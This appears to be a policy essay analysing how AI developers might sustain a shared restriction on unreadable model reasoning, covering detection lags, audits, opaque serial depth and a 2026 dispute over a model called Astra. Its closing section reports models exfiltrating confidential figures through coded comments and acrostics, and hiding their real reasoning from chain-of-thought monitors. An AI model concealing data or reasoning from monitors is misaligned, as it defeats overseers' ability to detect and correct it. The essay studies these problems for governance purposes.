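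### How much hidden progress restraint survives

Firms usually have models in development that outsiders can't see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profits and creates danger only once the firm deploys it, which is also when the rival first learns of it.

Suppose one firm secretly starts racing while the other paces. After time *L*, the first firm deploys something more advanced than its rival expected. The rival starts racing at once, but its own faster progress takes another *L* to reach the market. By then, the defector has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps for as long as both race. Retaliation therefore doesn't bring the rivals back to even odds, as it did in the repeated game.

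Three results follow:

- If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is unstable whatever the lag.
- If the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff and the hazard never reaches the upper one, pacing is stable up to a longest lag, *L*\*. A longer lag lets a defector build too large a lead before its rival can respond.
- If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable at any lag. Neither firm would want to race even if its rival never responded.

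The formula for *L*\* is easy to solve when the hazard is constant. The values in the earlier table give the following longest lags.

| Hazard | Longest lag (units of time) | Longest lag if a unit is five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 21 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 37 months |

Greater danger can therefore make up for slower discovery. Firms that barely prefer pacing need to see each other's progress almost immediately, while firms that are very afraid of disaster can tolerate years of secrecy. More patient firms can also tolerate a longer lag before discovery. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.7 from 12 months to 28. However, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

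A delay in learning that a rival has stopped also makes it harder to end a race that has already started. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, endless racing becomes self-enforcing once this news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average.

If the firms distrust each other, faster news can do harm by encouraging each to keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 per cent. The firms can still agree to stop together when the average delay in news is longer than about 2.3 units. With a shorter delay, that agreement collapses because both prefer to wait for proof. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

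### From speed to legibility

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is about how fast firms develop AI, not whether people can follow what it does, but a legibility restriction might work much like its speed limit. If a developer uses only plans that its reviewers understand, and the reviewers learn to follow more advanced plans at speed *g*, the developer can advance no faster than *g*. A developer without the restriction can advance at speed 1. The restricted developer then falls behind in capability at a rate of 1 − *g*, and the gap grows over time.

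On this reading, better reviewers make restraint more stable because both cutoffs are proportional to 1 − *g*. By analogy with the overshooting result, developers that have let their systems get far ahead of their reviewers may refuse to wait for the reviewers to catch up, even if they would have kept a restriction adopted earlier.

The comparison fails in some respects. A developer that drops a legibility restriction may improve its system's performance suddenly, for example by switching on a planner it has already built, which would leave its rival less time to respond than if it pulled ahead gradually. The danger in the model also depends only on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety, so two developers with equally capable systems would be in equal danger even if only one could read its system's reasoning. Finally, a paused firm in the model becomes safe once the safety threshold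 reaches it, but an unreadable system doesn't necessarily become readable with time.

A defector compares the lead it can build before anyone responds with the danger of the race that follows. The resulting relation between danger and the lag probably carries over to legibility limits, but not the model's specific cutoffs and lags, which depend on its assumptions about profits and so can't be used as estimates for legibility.

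### If one breakthrough ends the contest

The obvious objection is that a race to superintelligence may have a final winner. If nobody can challenge a defector that gets there first, the threat of retaliation is empty. Hunter Ash's worry about secretly built AGI is a version of this objection.

The incentive to defect is strongest if everyone knows when the contest will end. If two rivals know that the tenth quarter will be the last, both will defect in it because nobody can punish them afterward. Since both will defect in the tenth quarter, neither can deter a defection in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter.

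People don't usually behave this way in experiments. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had students play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas for small amounts of money. When players could see each other's choices and change their own at any moment, the median pair in most versions of the game cooperated with each other about 90 per cent of the time. When players could choose only once, cooperation almost disappeared. When the 60 seconds were divided into eight rounds, mutual cooperation averaged about 30 per cent.

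Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of rounds from two to 60, and cooperation rose almost steadily as the rounds got shorter. Their payoffs made cooperation no easier to sustain than those in the illustrative model. (T − R)/(T − P) ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 across their four versions, compared with 0.4 at *m* = 3 and 0.6 at *m* = 10 in the model.

Their explanation is that a player who waits too long to defect loses very little. In the easiest version, where mutual cooperation paid 10 points a round, a player who cooperated until just before the end could lose at most 8 points in total compared with defecting at the perfect time. That is 4 points a round over two rounds, but only 0.13 over 60. Defecting much too early loses far more, so continuing to cooperate is a good rule for a player who doesn't know when the other will defect.

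This result is only weakly reassuring about AI, because the final second of the experiment was worth no more than any other. In a race to superintelligence, the last step could be worth more than everything before it, so a player who kept cooperating slightly too long could lose almost the whole prize.

The objection is weaker if nobody knows when the breakthrough will come. Suppose two developers compete for a single prize, and in each quarter there is a 10 per cent chance that one of them makes the breakthrough that wins it. The payoffs T, R and P now apply once, at the moment of the breakthrough. A defector gets T if the breakthrough comes before its rival responds, and P if it comes later. The chance that the contest is still open after *k* quarters is 0.9^*k*, so restraint is stable when

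0.9^*k* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the same condition as for the repeated game with δ = 0.9, so it gives the same longest lags of eight quarters at *m* = 3 and four at *m* = 10. A potential defector holds back because its rival will probably respond before either of them wins, so restraint doesn't depend on anyone punishing the winner.

But defection may also bring the breakthrough closer. If it raises the chance of a breakthrough from 10 to 30 per cent a quarter, the longest lag that still sustains restraint falls to two quarters at *m* = 3 and one at *m* = 10. A lead that persists after the defection is discovered also weakens restraint. If the defector would still be 2.5 times as strong as its rival after both had dropped the restriction, its payoff from mutual defection would be 0.5, the same as from mutual restraint, so any lag long enough to build such a lead is too long, however patient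 the developers are.

### Keeping the follower's threat alive

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows how a threat of retaliation can work when knowledge accumulates and a single breakthrough ends the game. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In its model, two states build up knowledge of AI through research, which is costly and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Each discovery has some chance of leading to "transformative AI". In every later period, the first state to get it receives a benefit and the other bears a loss, and neither has any more moves.

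In the agreement that Stafford and Trager study, the follower gives up research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the follower, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, both states permanently return to the race. The agreement holds even though the leader keeps its final discovery to itself, because neither state knows in advance which discovery will be the last.

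Whether the agreement holds can depend on how far the follower is behind the leader. In one example, where the winner gains 1 in each period and the loser loses 4, it holds only when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower that is one discovery behind would rather race because it might well win. If the follower is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing, since it has little to fear from a race.

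Higher stakes can help sustain the agreement. If the loser in this example loses only 1 in each period, the agreement fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to keep sharing. In the illustrative model, by contrast, a greater loss from defeat weakened restraint. In Stafford and Trager's model, a greater loss also gives the follower a stronger reason to race, but it gives the leader a stronger reason to keep the follower out of the race.

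Paying the follower can fail where sharing knowledge works. While the follower takes the money and does no research, the gap widens until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A follower that sees this coming will return to research before it falls that far behind. The leader expects this and stops paying even earlier, so the deal may never start. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to return to the race. Under other conditions, only payments work.

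Stafford and Trager also model a follower that can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. The possibility of secret research rules out some agreements, but others remain possible even though the leader cannot check for it. If the breakthrough is probably far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, the follower does better to receive the leader's discoveries for free than to pay for a secret programme.

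Their historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got help with civilian nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. But one historian rejects the view that the treaty was such a bargain, and some studies find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

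Under a legibility agreement, a front-runner could likewise share its readable models, or its methods for reviewing plans, with followers that kept the restriction, and withhold them from any that defected. The front-runner would have a reason to keep sharing because followers could threaten to drop the restriction if it stopped. But in Stafford and Trager's agreement, only the follower gives up anything dangerous, while the leader keeps trying to build transformative AI. Their agreement shows how a leader can keep a follower out of a race, which is easier than getting both to limit themselves.

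### Retaliation that comes too late or costs too much

Gan asks how long two countries that have both paused AI development could deter each other from secretly resuming it. Deterrence requires that each country be able to discover the other's cheating and restart its own programme before it loses its position. With Gan's assumed payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6), the chance of discovery in time must be at least 32 per cent. This threshold is again (T − R)/(T − P), with the chance of timely discovery in place of δ^*k*. A 32 per cent chance makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

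The leader has less time to respond to cheating as the pause goes on, because a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. In Gan's simulation, a leader that took ten months to discover the cheating could still respond in time if the follower had started at the beginning of the pause, but not if it had started a year in. Deterrence therefore requires more monitoring as the pause continues, and after month 18.9 the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the pause. If both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research, the pause would be worth more to them, and they could sustain it until month 25.5.

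Equal rivals have less time, because a country that secretly resumes is immediately ahead. In this example, they could never sustain the pause if a lead worth six months of full-speed progress were decisive. If a decisive lead required 12 months' worth, they could sustain the pause until month 12.4.

These results assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that secretly resumed at the start would overtake a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months, but would still lose the race to the final milestone. If only that milestone mattered, the secret programme would give the follower no decisive advantage.

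Retaliation can also be too dangerous to carry out. A developer that drops its own legibility restriction adds to a danger it shares with its rival, so the worse the danger is, the less the rival will believe a threat to do so. This happens in Gan's example when the payoffs use the simulation's own risks, including an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race from the start. The leader would then rather stay paused than retaliate against a follower that cheats, so its threat doesn't deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the countries can sustain the pause from then until month 10.4.

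When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race to 28 per cent, the threat of retaliation is credible from the first day. But the lower risk also makes avoiding the race worth less, so the countries would stop paying for enough monitoring within days. If monitoring cost half as much, they would stop after about five months.

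## What rivals can see of each other's defection

The prospect of retaliation deters a developer from dropping the legibility restriction only if its rivals would find out. How soon they would find out, and how sure they could be, depends on which part of its work the developer changes.

### What shows from outside

Rivals can buy access to a released model and test it. If they can also read its raw chain of thought, they can check whether it is still in ordinary language. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that any drift away from ordinary language is obvious on inspection. But developers have reasons to show customers only a summary. Competitors could train their own models on the raw text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

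A model's architecture, the design of its network, is much harder to infer. If a new model answers hard questions quickly and writes little, it may be reasoning in its internal state, or it may just be larger or better trained. The model's training is even harder to check. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer penalised the model for expressing certain thoughts in its chain of thought.

Rivals can see almost nothing of the systems a company uses only internally. A developer could sell a readable model while using an unreadable one for research, and rivals might notice only that its products were improving unusually fast. Compliance with a restriction on plans is just as hard to observe, because it depends on whether reviewers understood a plan before they approved it, and the finished product doesn't reveal that. These hidden defections are especially tempting because they add capability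 without provoking a response.

### Opaque serial depth

A developer could let rivals learn something about an architecture without revealing the rest of it by publishing one number, its *opaque serial depth*. This is roughly how much step-by-step computation a model can do before it has to write something down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break the model's computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and mark the points where people can read what the model passes along, such as the words of its chain of thought. They define the depth as the number of operations on the longest path between two readable points.

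Only operations that have to run one after another add to the depth. Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of 2, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. In one example, a network has two hidden layers of four units each. The first layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3 and a total of 9.

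Strictly, the depth is measured on the shallowest arrangement of operations that computes the same result. Finding that arrangement for a large model is probably impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds are 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Changing the design can raise the depth far more than making the model bigger does. In the next table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the size of the internal state and C the number of latent reasoning steps.

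| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with readable text | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes its internal state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with a latent chain of thought | C × L(log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit |

A transformer that took 1,000 latent steps instead of writing 1,000 tokens would have about 1,000 times the depth. A rival that knew the transformer's depth would almost certainly notice the change.

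A model's measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a block of text and refines it over many steps. Its depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary Gemma model if the drafts and other data passed between steps don't count as readable, but only 1.1 times if they do. A developer that chose its own definition could report the lower figure.

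*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed definition under which a model's text counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce material humans can understand there, and if the developer hasn't added outputs without such meaning or altered the model to use the text as a code for something else. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training plan and the intended use can then work out the opaque serial depth before training begins.

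To make this possible, they ignore the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, even where it makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. A developer could therefore keep its model's depth the same while the model's reasoning became steadily harder to read.

### Reporting depth before release

In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asks companies to report the depth of their leading models. The reports would cover every general-purpose internal model, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company could give the depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth.

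Redwood Research wants companies to publish their policies on architectures that allow more latent reasoning, and to reveal roughly how much of their research computing and staff they devote to such architectures. An outside evaluator would verify the figures but wouldn't have to see the architectures. Redwood thinks interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements to the evaluator, could be enough.

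These reports would let rivals see a defection while a company was still preparing it. Redwood Research notes that a company can also abandon an architecture more cheaply at this stage. It suggests reviewing the evidence on monitorability regularly, for example every six months. If depth reports followed the same schedule, rivals might learn of a defection within two quarters. In the repeated game at *m* = 3, two equal developers could tolerate a lag of up to eight quarters, but only a much shorter one if defecting also brought a decisive breakthrough closer.

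A low depth would not rule out every kind of hidden reasoning. Redwood Research warns that AI agents could exchange parts of their internal states while barely increasing the depth, so it also asks for information about how agents communicate. A company planning to defect could refuse to take part. Its silence would look suspicious if most of its rivals reported, but it could plausibly claim to be protecting trade secrets.

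Sheffield and colleagues quote a public statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Independent verification would make such a claim more useful to a rival deciding whether to hold back.

### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information and gave all three companies the same marks.

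| Information | What it would tell a rival | Disclosure by each company |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs its chain of thought | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether people can follow the text | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitors | Partial |
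| Uplift | How much better monitors do when they can read the reasoning | Full |

A partial mark could mean that a company tested only one kind of task, published the result in a research paper instead of its standard safety report, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure would help developers coordinate. Most leading developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that competitors will too. Disclosure could provide that assurance in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would help only by exposing defectors to retaliation or a damaged reputation. Davies and Bearman concede that concern for reputation may not be enough to deter defection, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after disclosing that its monitorability had fallen.

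The existing disclosures give limited assurance even in a stag hunt. Companies define and measure monitorability differently, so a rival can't easily tell which of two models is more monitorable. Most of the results also come from the companies' own private tests. The audit covers only American developers, so it can't reassure an American company worried about a Chinese one.

The figures also don't show why monitorability has changed. It could fall because of a new architecture, training on the chain of thought, or making an ordinary model larger. Davies and Bearman mostly chose to measure results rather than causes because outsiders can verify results more easily and companies are more willing to share them. But a rival deciding whether to retaliate needs to know whether the developer caused the fall by breaking the agreement.

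### Rules about designs and rules about results

An agreement could ban certain architectures, or it could allow any architecture if the finished model passes a monitorability test. The two rules require a developer to give something up at different times, which changes how tempting they are to break.

Suppose training a model costs 50, and a readable model earns 80 while one with latent reasoning earns 100. Before training, a ban on latent architectures costs the developer 20. If the developer has already trained a latent model and it fails the test, obeying the rule costs 70, because the developer would spend another 50 on a readable model that earns 80, when it could earn 100 by using the latent one anyway.

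A developer that foresaw this might avoid the latent architecture, but only if it thought failure fairly likely. With these figures, even a developer that intended to obey the test would choose the latent model if it put the chance of failing below 29 per cent. If the model then failed, the developer would face the larger temptation to cheat.

A 2026 forum exchange, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, sets out the case for each rule. The opening post proposes a rule about results, under which companies would use a model internally only if their monitors could catch it attempting sophisticated sabotage. The post argues that latent reasoning is bad almost entirely because it could help a model hide such attempts, so people who think latent reasoning is harmless should be able to demonstrate that. A company whose model failed this test could improve its monitoring or undo whatever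 made the model harder to monitor.

A reply objects that it is hard to win this argument once the model exists. Staff will have worked very hard on it, and the company will have strong reasons to use it. They will argue about whether the test was fair and whether the improved monitoring is good enough, and the decision will always lean towards deployment. Because retraining is expensive, the company will probably try a cheap partial fix. The reply adds that a test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought of, while a readable chain of thought can reveal others.

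The original poster answers that it is easier to get a latent design removed from the next model when there is clear evidence that it is harmful. The commenter agrees that evidence helps, but doubts that it will arrive in time. A new architecture might do little for silent reasoning at first but make this ability grow faster from one generation of models to the next, and by the time anyone noticed, the company could be too committed to change course.

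The invented figures support the reply, because under them a ban on designs is much easier to keep. But the opening post has a point that a ban is harder to agree on. A developer that doesn't yet believe latent reasoning is dangerous has little reason to give it up, and under a ban it would lose the full 20 even if the latent model turned out to be safe. The reply suggests combining the two rules, so that a ban on certain architectures takes some pressure off the later tests. It also suggests that companies could commit to publishing their test results instead of reaching a set score, which would give them less reason to argue over the method.

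Rivals can also respond earlier when a developer breaks a rule about designs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about limits on large training runs. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, their information comes too late to serve as a warning.

### Missed defections and false alarms

A monitoring system can miss a defection, which rewards cheating, or report one that never happened, which starts needless retaliation. Adding an auditor to the repeated game shows how the two errors interact. Each quarter, the auditor reports whether both developers have kept the restriction. If it reports a defection, both drop the restriction for good. At *m* = 3 and δ = 0.9, the quarterly payoffs are T = 0.60, R = 0.50 and P = 0.35.

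Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm in a quarter when both have kept the restriction. Restraint is stable if the chance of an alarm after a real defection is at least

*f* + (T − R)[1 − δ(1 − *f*)] / [δ(R − P)].

| Chance of a false alarm per quarter | Average wait for the first false alarm | Chance of catching a defection needed per quarter | Benefit of restraint lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
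| 0% | None ever comes | 7% | 0% |
| 5% | 5 years | 16% | 31% |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 24% | 47% |
| 20% | 15 months | 41% | 64% |

False alarms end agreements that both sides were keeping. They also encourage cheating, because an agreement that will probably collapse by mistake is less worth preserving. With these payoffs, offsetting each extra percentage point of false alarms takes about 1.7 extra points of detection. An auditor that caught more defections only by treating every doubtful case as a violation could therefore make restraint less stable.

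Shorter retaliation would waste less after a false alarm, but it would also punish defectors less, so the auditor would have to catch them more reliably.

Nuclear negotiators faced this problem with underground tests, which seismologists could not always distinguish from earthquakes. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

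The arms race in long-range missiles shows how much damage a false alarm can do. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would give up the race. The US Air Force was already estimating that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. In 1961, when the United States had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. An AI developer that exaggerated its progress to impress investors could provoke its rivals in the same way.

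### When knowing a rival's strength adds danger

Rivals who watch each other for signs of defection also learn how capable the other is. Emery-Xu and colleagues study what this knowledge does to a race between two states, using the model in *Racing to the Precipice* with an element of luck added, so that the state with the higher score (capability minus safety level) doesn't always win. If one state's score is higher than the other's by *x*, it wins with probability

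1/(1 + e^(−*dx*)),

where *d* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *d* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and at *d* = 20 it gives 88 per cent.

As in the older model, states that learn each other's capability become more careful if they are far apart and more reckless if they are nearly equal. If each state knows only its own capability, much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks because they suspect they are behind.

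Which effect is stronger depends on the race's decisiveness, *d*. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when *d* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. In a less decisive race, two states that know they are level stop cutting precautions because they gain little by it. States that don't know where their rival stands adjust more slowly. The race is never safer when states know only their own capability than when they know neither.

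At a decisiveness of 6, which is very high, a state that gave up all its precautions would win 99.8 per cent of the time against an equally capable state that gave up none. In the illustrative model, a developer would need an *m* of about 400 to win that often. If dropping a legibility restriction is like giving up all precautions, a capability ratio of 10 corresponds to a decisiveness of only 2.3. This comparison is crude, and the crossing point changes with the model's other values, but it suggests that knowing each other's strength is more likely to make rivals' race over legibility safer than more dangerous, except perhaps close to a decisive breakthrough.

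Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race |
| **Capabilities public** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The cases fit the theory loosely. The United States misjudged who was ahead in the missile race, while states in the model may be uncertain but don't start from mistaken estimates. Four chosen examples also can't show how often the pattern holds.

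Rivals can learn whether a developer is keeping to a restriction without learning much about how capable its models are. A verified figure for a model's opaque serial depth would show compliance while revealing fairly little about ability, since two models of equal depth can differ greatly in ability. Giving a rival access to an unreleased model would reveal both compliance and ability.

### Inspections that reveal too much

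Rivals seldom open their facilities to inspectors, even if doing so can reduce errors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough that the first state would probably be caught if it cheated, but not so much about its weaknesses that the second would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the first state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

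Coe and Vaynman find that without the second requirement, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The first state could make itself completely transparent, and its rival would respond to any cheating as quickly as if the state had armed openly. Neither would be worse off militarily, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

This reasoning may be too optimistic for a legibility restriction. A developer that honoured the agreement might need time to build unreadable systems, whereas without an agreement it would already have them. The model also includes undetected cheating but not false alarms, which would make an agreement harder to sustain.

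Iraq shows how damaging the conflict between the two requirements can be. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This secrecy made Iraq look guilty. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at hiding weapons, so finding no direct evidence of a programme did not reassure them. The United States invaded in 2003.

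The conflict is worst when inspectors need to see a place where a state keeps other secrets. An AI developer's architecture creates this problem, because rivals would need to know it to check a ban on latent reasoning and could then copy it. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic's warning that sharing information about architectures "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks". A leak would help followers catch up, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a front-runner with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions.

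Companies can reduce this risk by using an evaluator that both sides trust. Davies and Bearman report that in a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit evaluator, developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought on agreed terms. Redwood Research's plan to rely on interviews would reveal even less. Both approaches look weaker between hostile states. The United States and China might not agree on an evaluator, and an employee who reported a secret military programme could face prosecution.

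Better technology doesn't necessarily make defection easier to see. Daley argues that the analysis needed to detect a forbidden training run could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. A state that feared this would release less data. Its rival would then be less certain and demand more access, which would increase the first state's fear of spying. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes monitoring that gives inspectors only the evidence they need and lets the inspected side check what they collected and kept.

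Coe and Vaynman find that states have mostly agreed to limit weapons they could monitor without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which they could track through espionage, but did not limit their armies or air forces. By analogy, AI developers would find it easiest to restrict the models they release. Those restrictions would not cover systems used only internally, so each developer would have a reason to keep its least readable models for internal use.

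## How the shared norm of readable reasoning has held up

The closest AI developers have come to a shared legibility restriction is an informal norm that leading models should reason in text people can read. It took shape in 2025, and in September 2026 several researchers accused OpenAI of breaking it.

### Advice that bound nobody

The norm's main document is the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but nobody from a Chinese developer. According to a note on the first page, they speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers.

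In their paper, Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. Their advice on architectures is mild. Developers "might consider" whether to go ahead with a design whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and should then explain their decision in the system card, the safety report for a new model. A developer could follow this advice and still release a model with unreadable reasoning. They also warn that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form might rule out training methods that would make models safer.

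The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, went further in an issue brief of January 2026. It advises developers, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until researchers have another equally effective way to see inside models. It adds that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but much less readable. But it also says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

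A developer considers latent reasoning because it expects a better or cheaper AI model, so it does not expect "all else equal" to hold. In the illustrative model, a developer that loses nothing by keeping the restriction (*m* = 1) will keep it without any advice, provided that defecting carries some danger. Turning down a slight gain is only a small sacrifice, but where defection is fairly safe, even a slight gain is enough to tempt a developer.

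Neither document sets a penalty or gives anyone the job of checking, but developers did adopt the parts of the advice that were easy to follow. By late 2025, system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability, one of the paper's lead authors said in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. These filings give the regulator information about a model's reasoning, but don't oblige the developer to keep that reasoning readable.

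Before the paper came out, OpenAI already had its own rule against rewarding or punishing a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains that the company hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look presentable. OpenAI has admitted that it accidentally broke the rule while training several models before GPT-5.5, though it found no clear loss of monitorability as a result.

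### The report about Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used *recurrent depth*. In this design, also called a looped transformer, repeated passes through the same layers let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. Geiping and colleagues used the same design. It is commercially attractive because it gets more out of each unit of computing. Kahn (2026) notes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models at the time.

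Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was right, the company had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to the July intrusion at Hugging Face, after which reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to work out what they had done.

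Kahn reports that several researchers worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow how models reasoned. One defection spread the same way in the game with six developers, but here the first step might be small enough to do little harm itself.

Pachocki replied on social media that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He didn't deny that the company's models used recurrence, but said their opaque serial depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

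Pachocki, Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, another prominent critic, all helped write the 2025 paper, so the dispute was partly about what their own advice meant.

According to Constantin, Pachocki also warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay of the same name, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings that might have started such a race. In a stag hunt, even a false belief that rivals have defected is enough to make a developer defect, so OpenAI would have had good reason to correct an exaggerated report. But a developer that had defected would also want its rivals to keep restraining themselves, so reassurance alone is weak evidence that a developer hasn't defected.

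The depth figure is more informative. GPT-4, a 2023 model, couldn't get far without writing its reasoning down, and Hashim infers that a model with at most twice its depth must still write out much of its reasoning. The repeated passes in Geiping and colleagues' model raised its effective number of layers more than sixteenfold. The two ratios use different baselines, but they suggest that OpenAI used recurrence sparingly. Its rivals had to take the figure on trust, because no outside evaluator had confirmed it.

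### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* lists the model's lower monitorability among the most important things to know about the launch. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details. OpenAI used the tests from its 2025 study and varied how much the monitoring model could see.

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol |
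|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final answers only | Easier to monitor |
| Everything | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

Most of the loss in monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so they left out evidence the monitor needed. But in two test settings, Astra was harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. The researchers' changes to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reason it gave in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to those changes.

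The better result for actions is partly due to clumsiness. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol hid them more subtly, in places such as acrostics and picture captions.

Astra could still do far more than earlier models when OpenAI stopped it from reasoning in text. The card refers to evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that Astra's *time horizon* without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. A harmful act that fits within this horizon might leave no trace in the model's written reasoning.

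Astra was also much better at controlling what its reasoning looked like. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, the researchers asked a history question and told the model to think about anything else. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by a window, and Astra then answered correctly.

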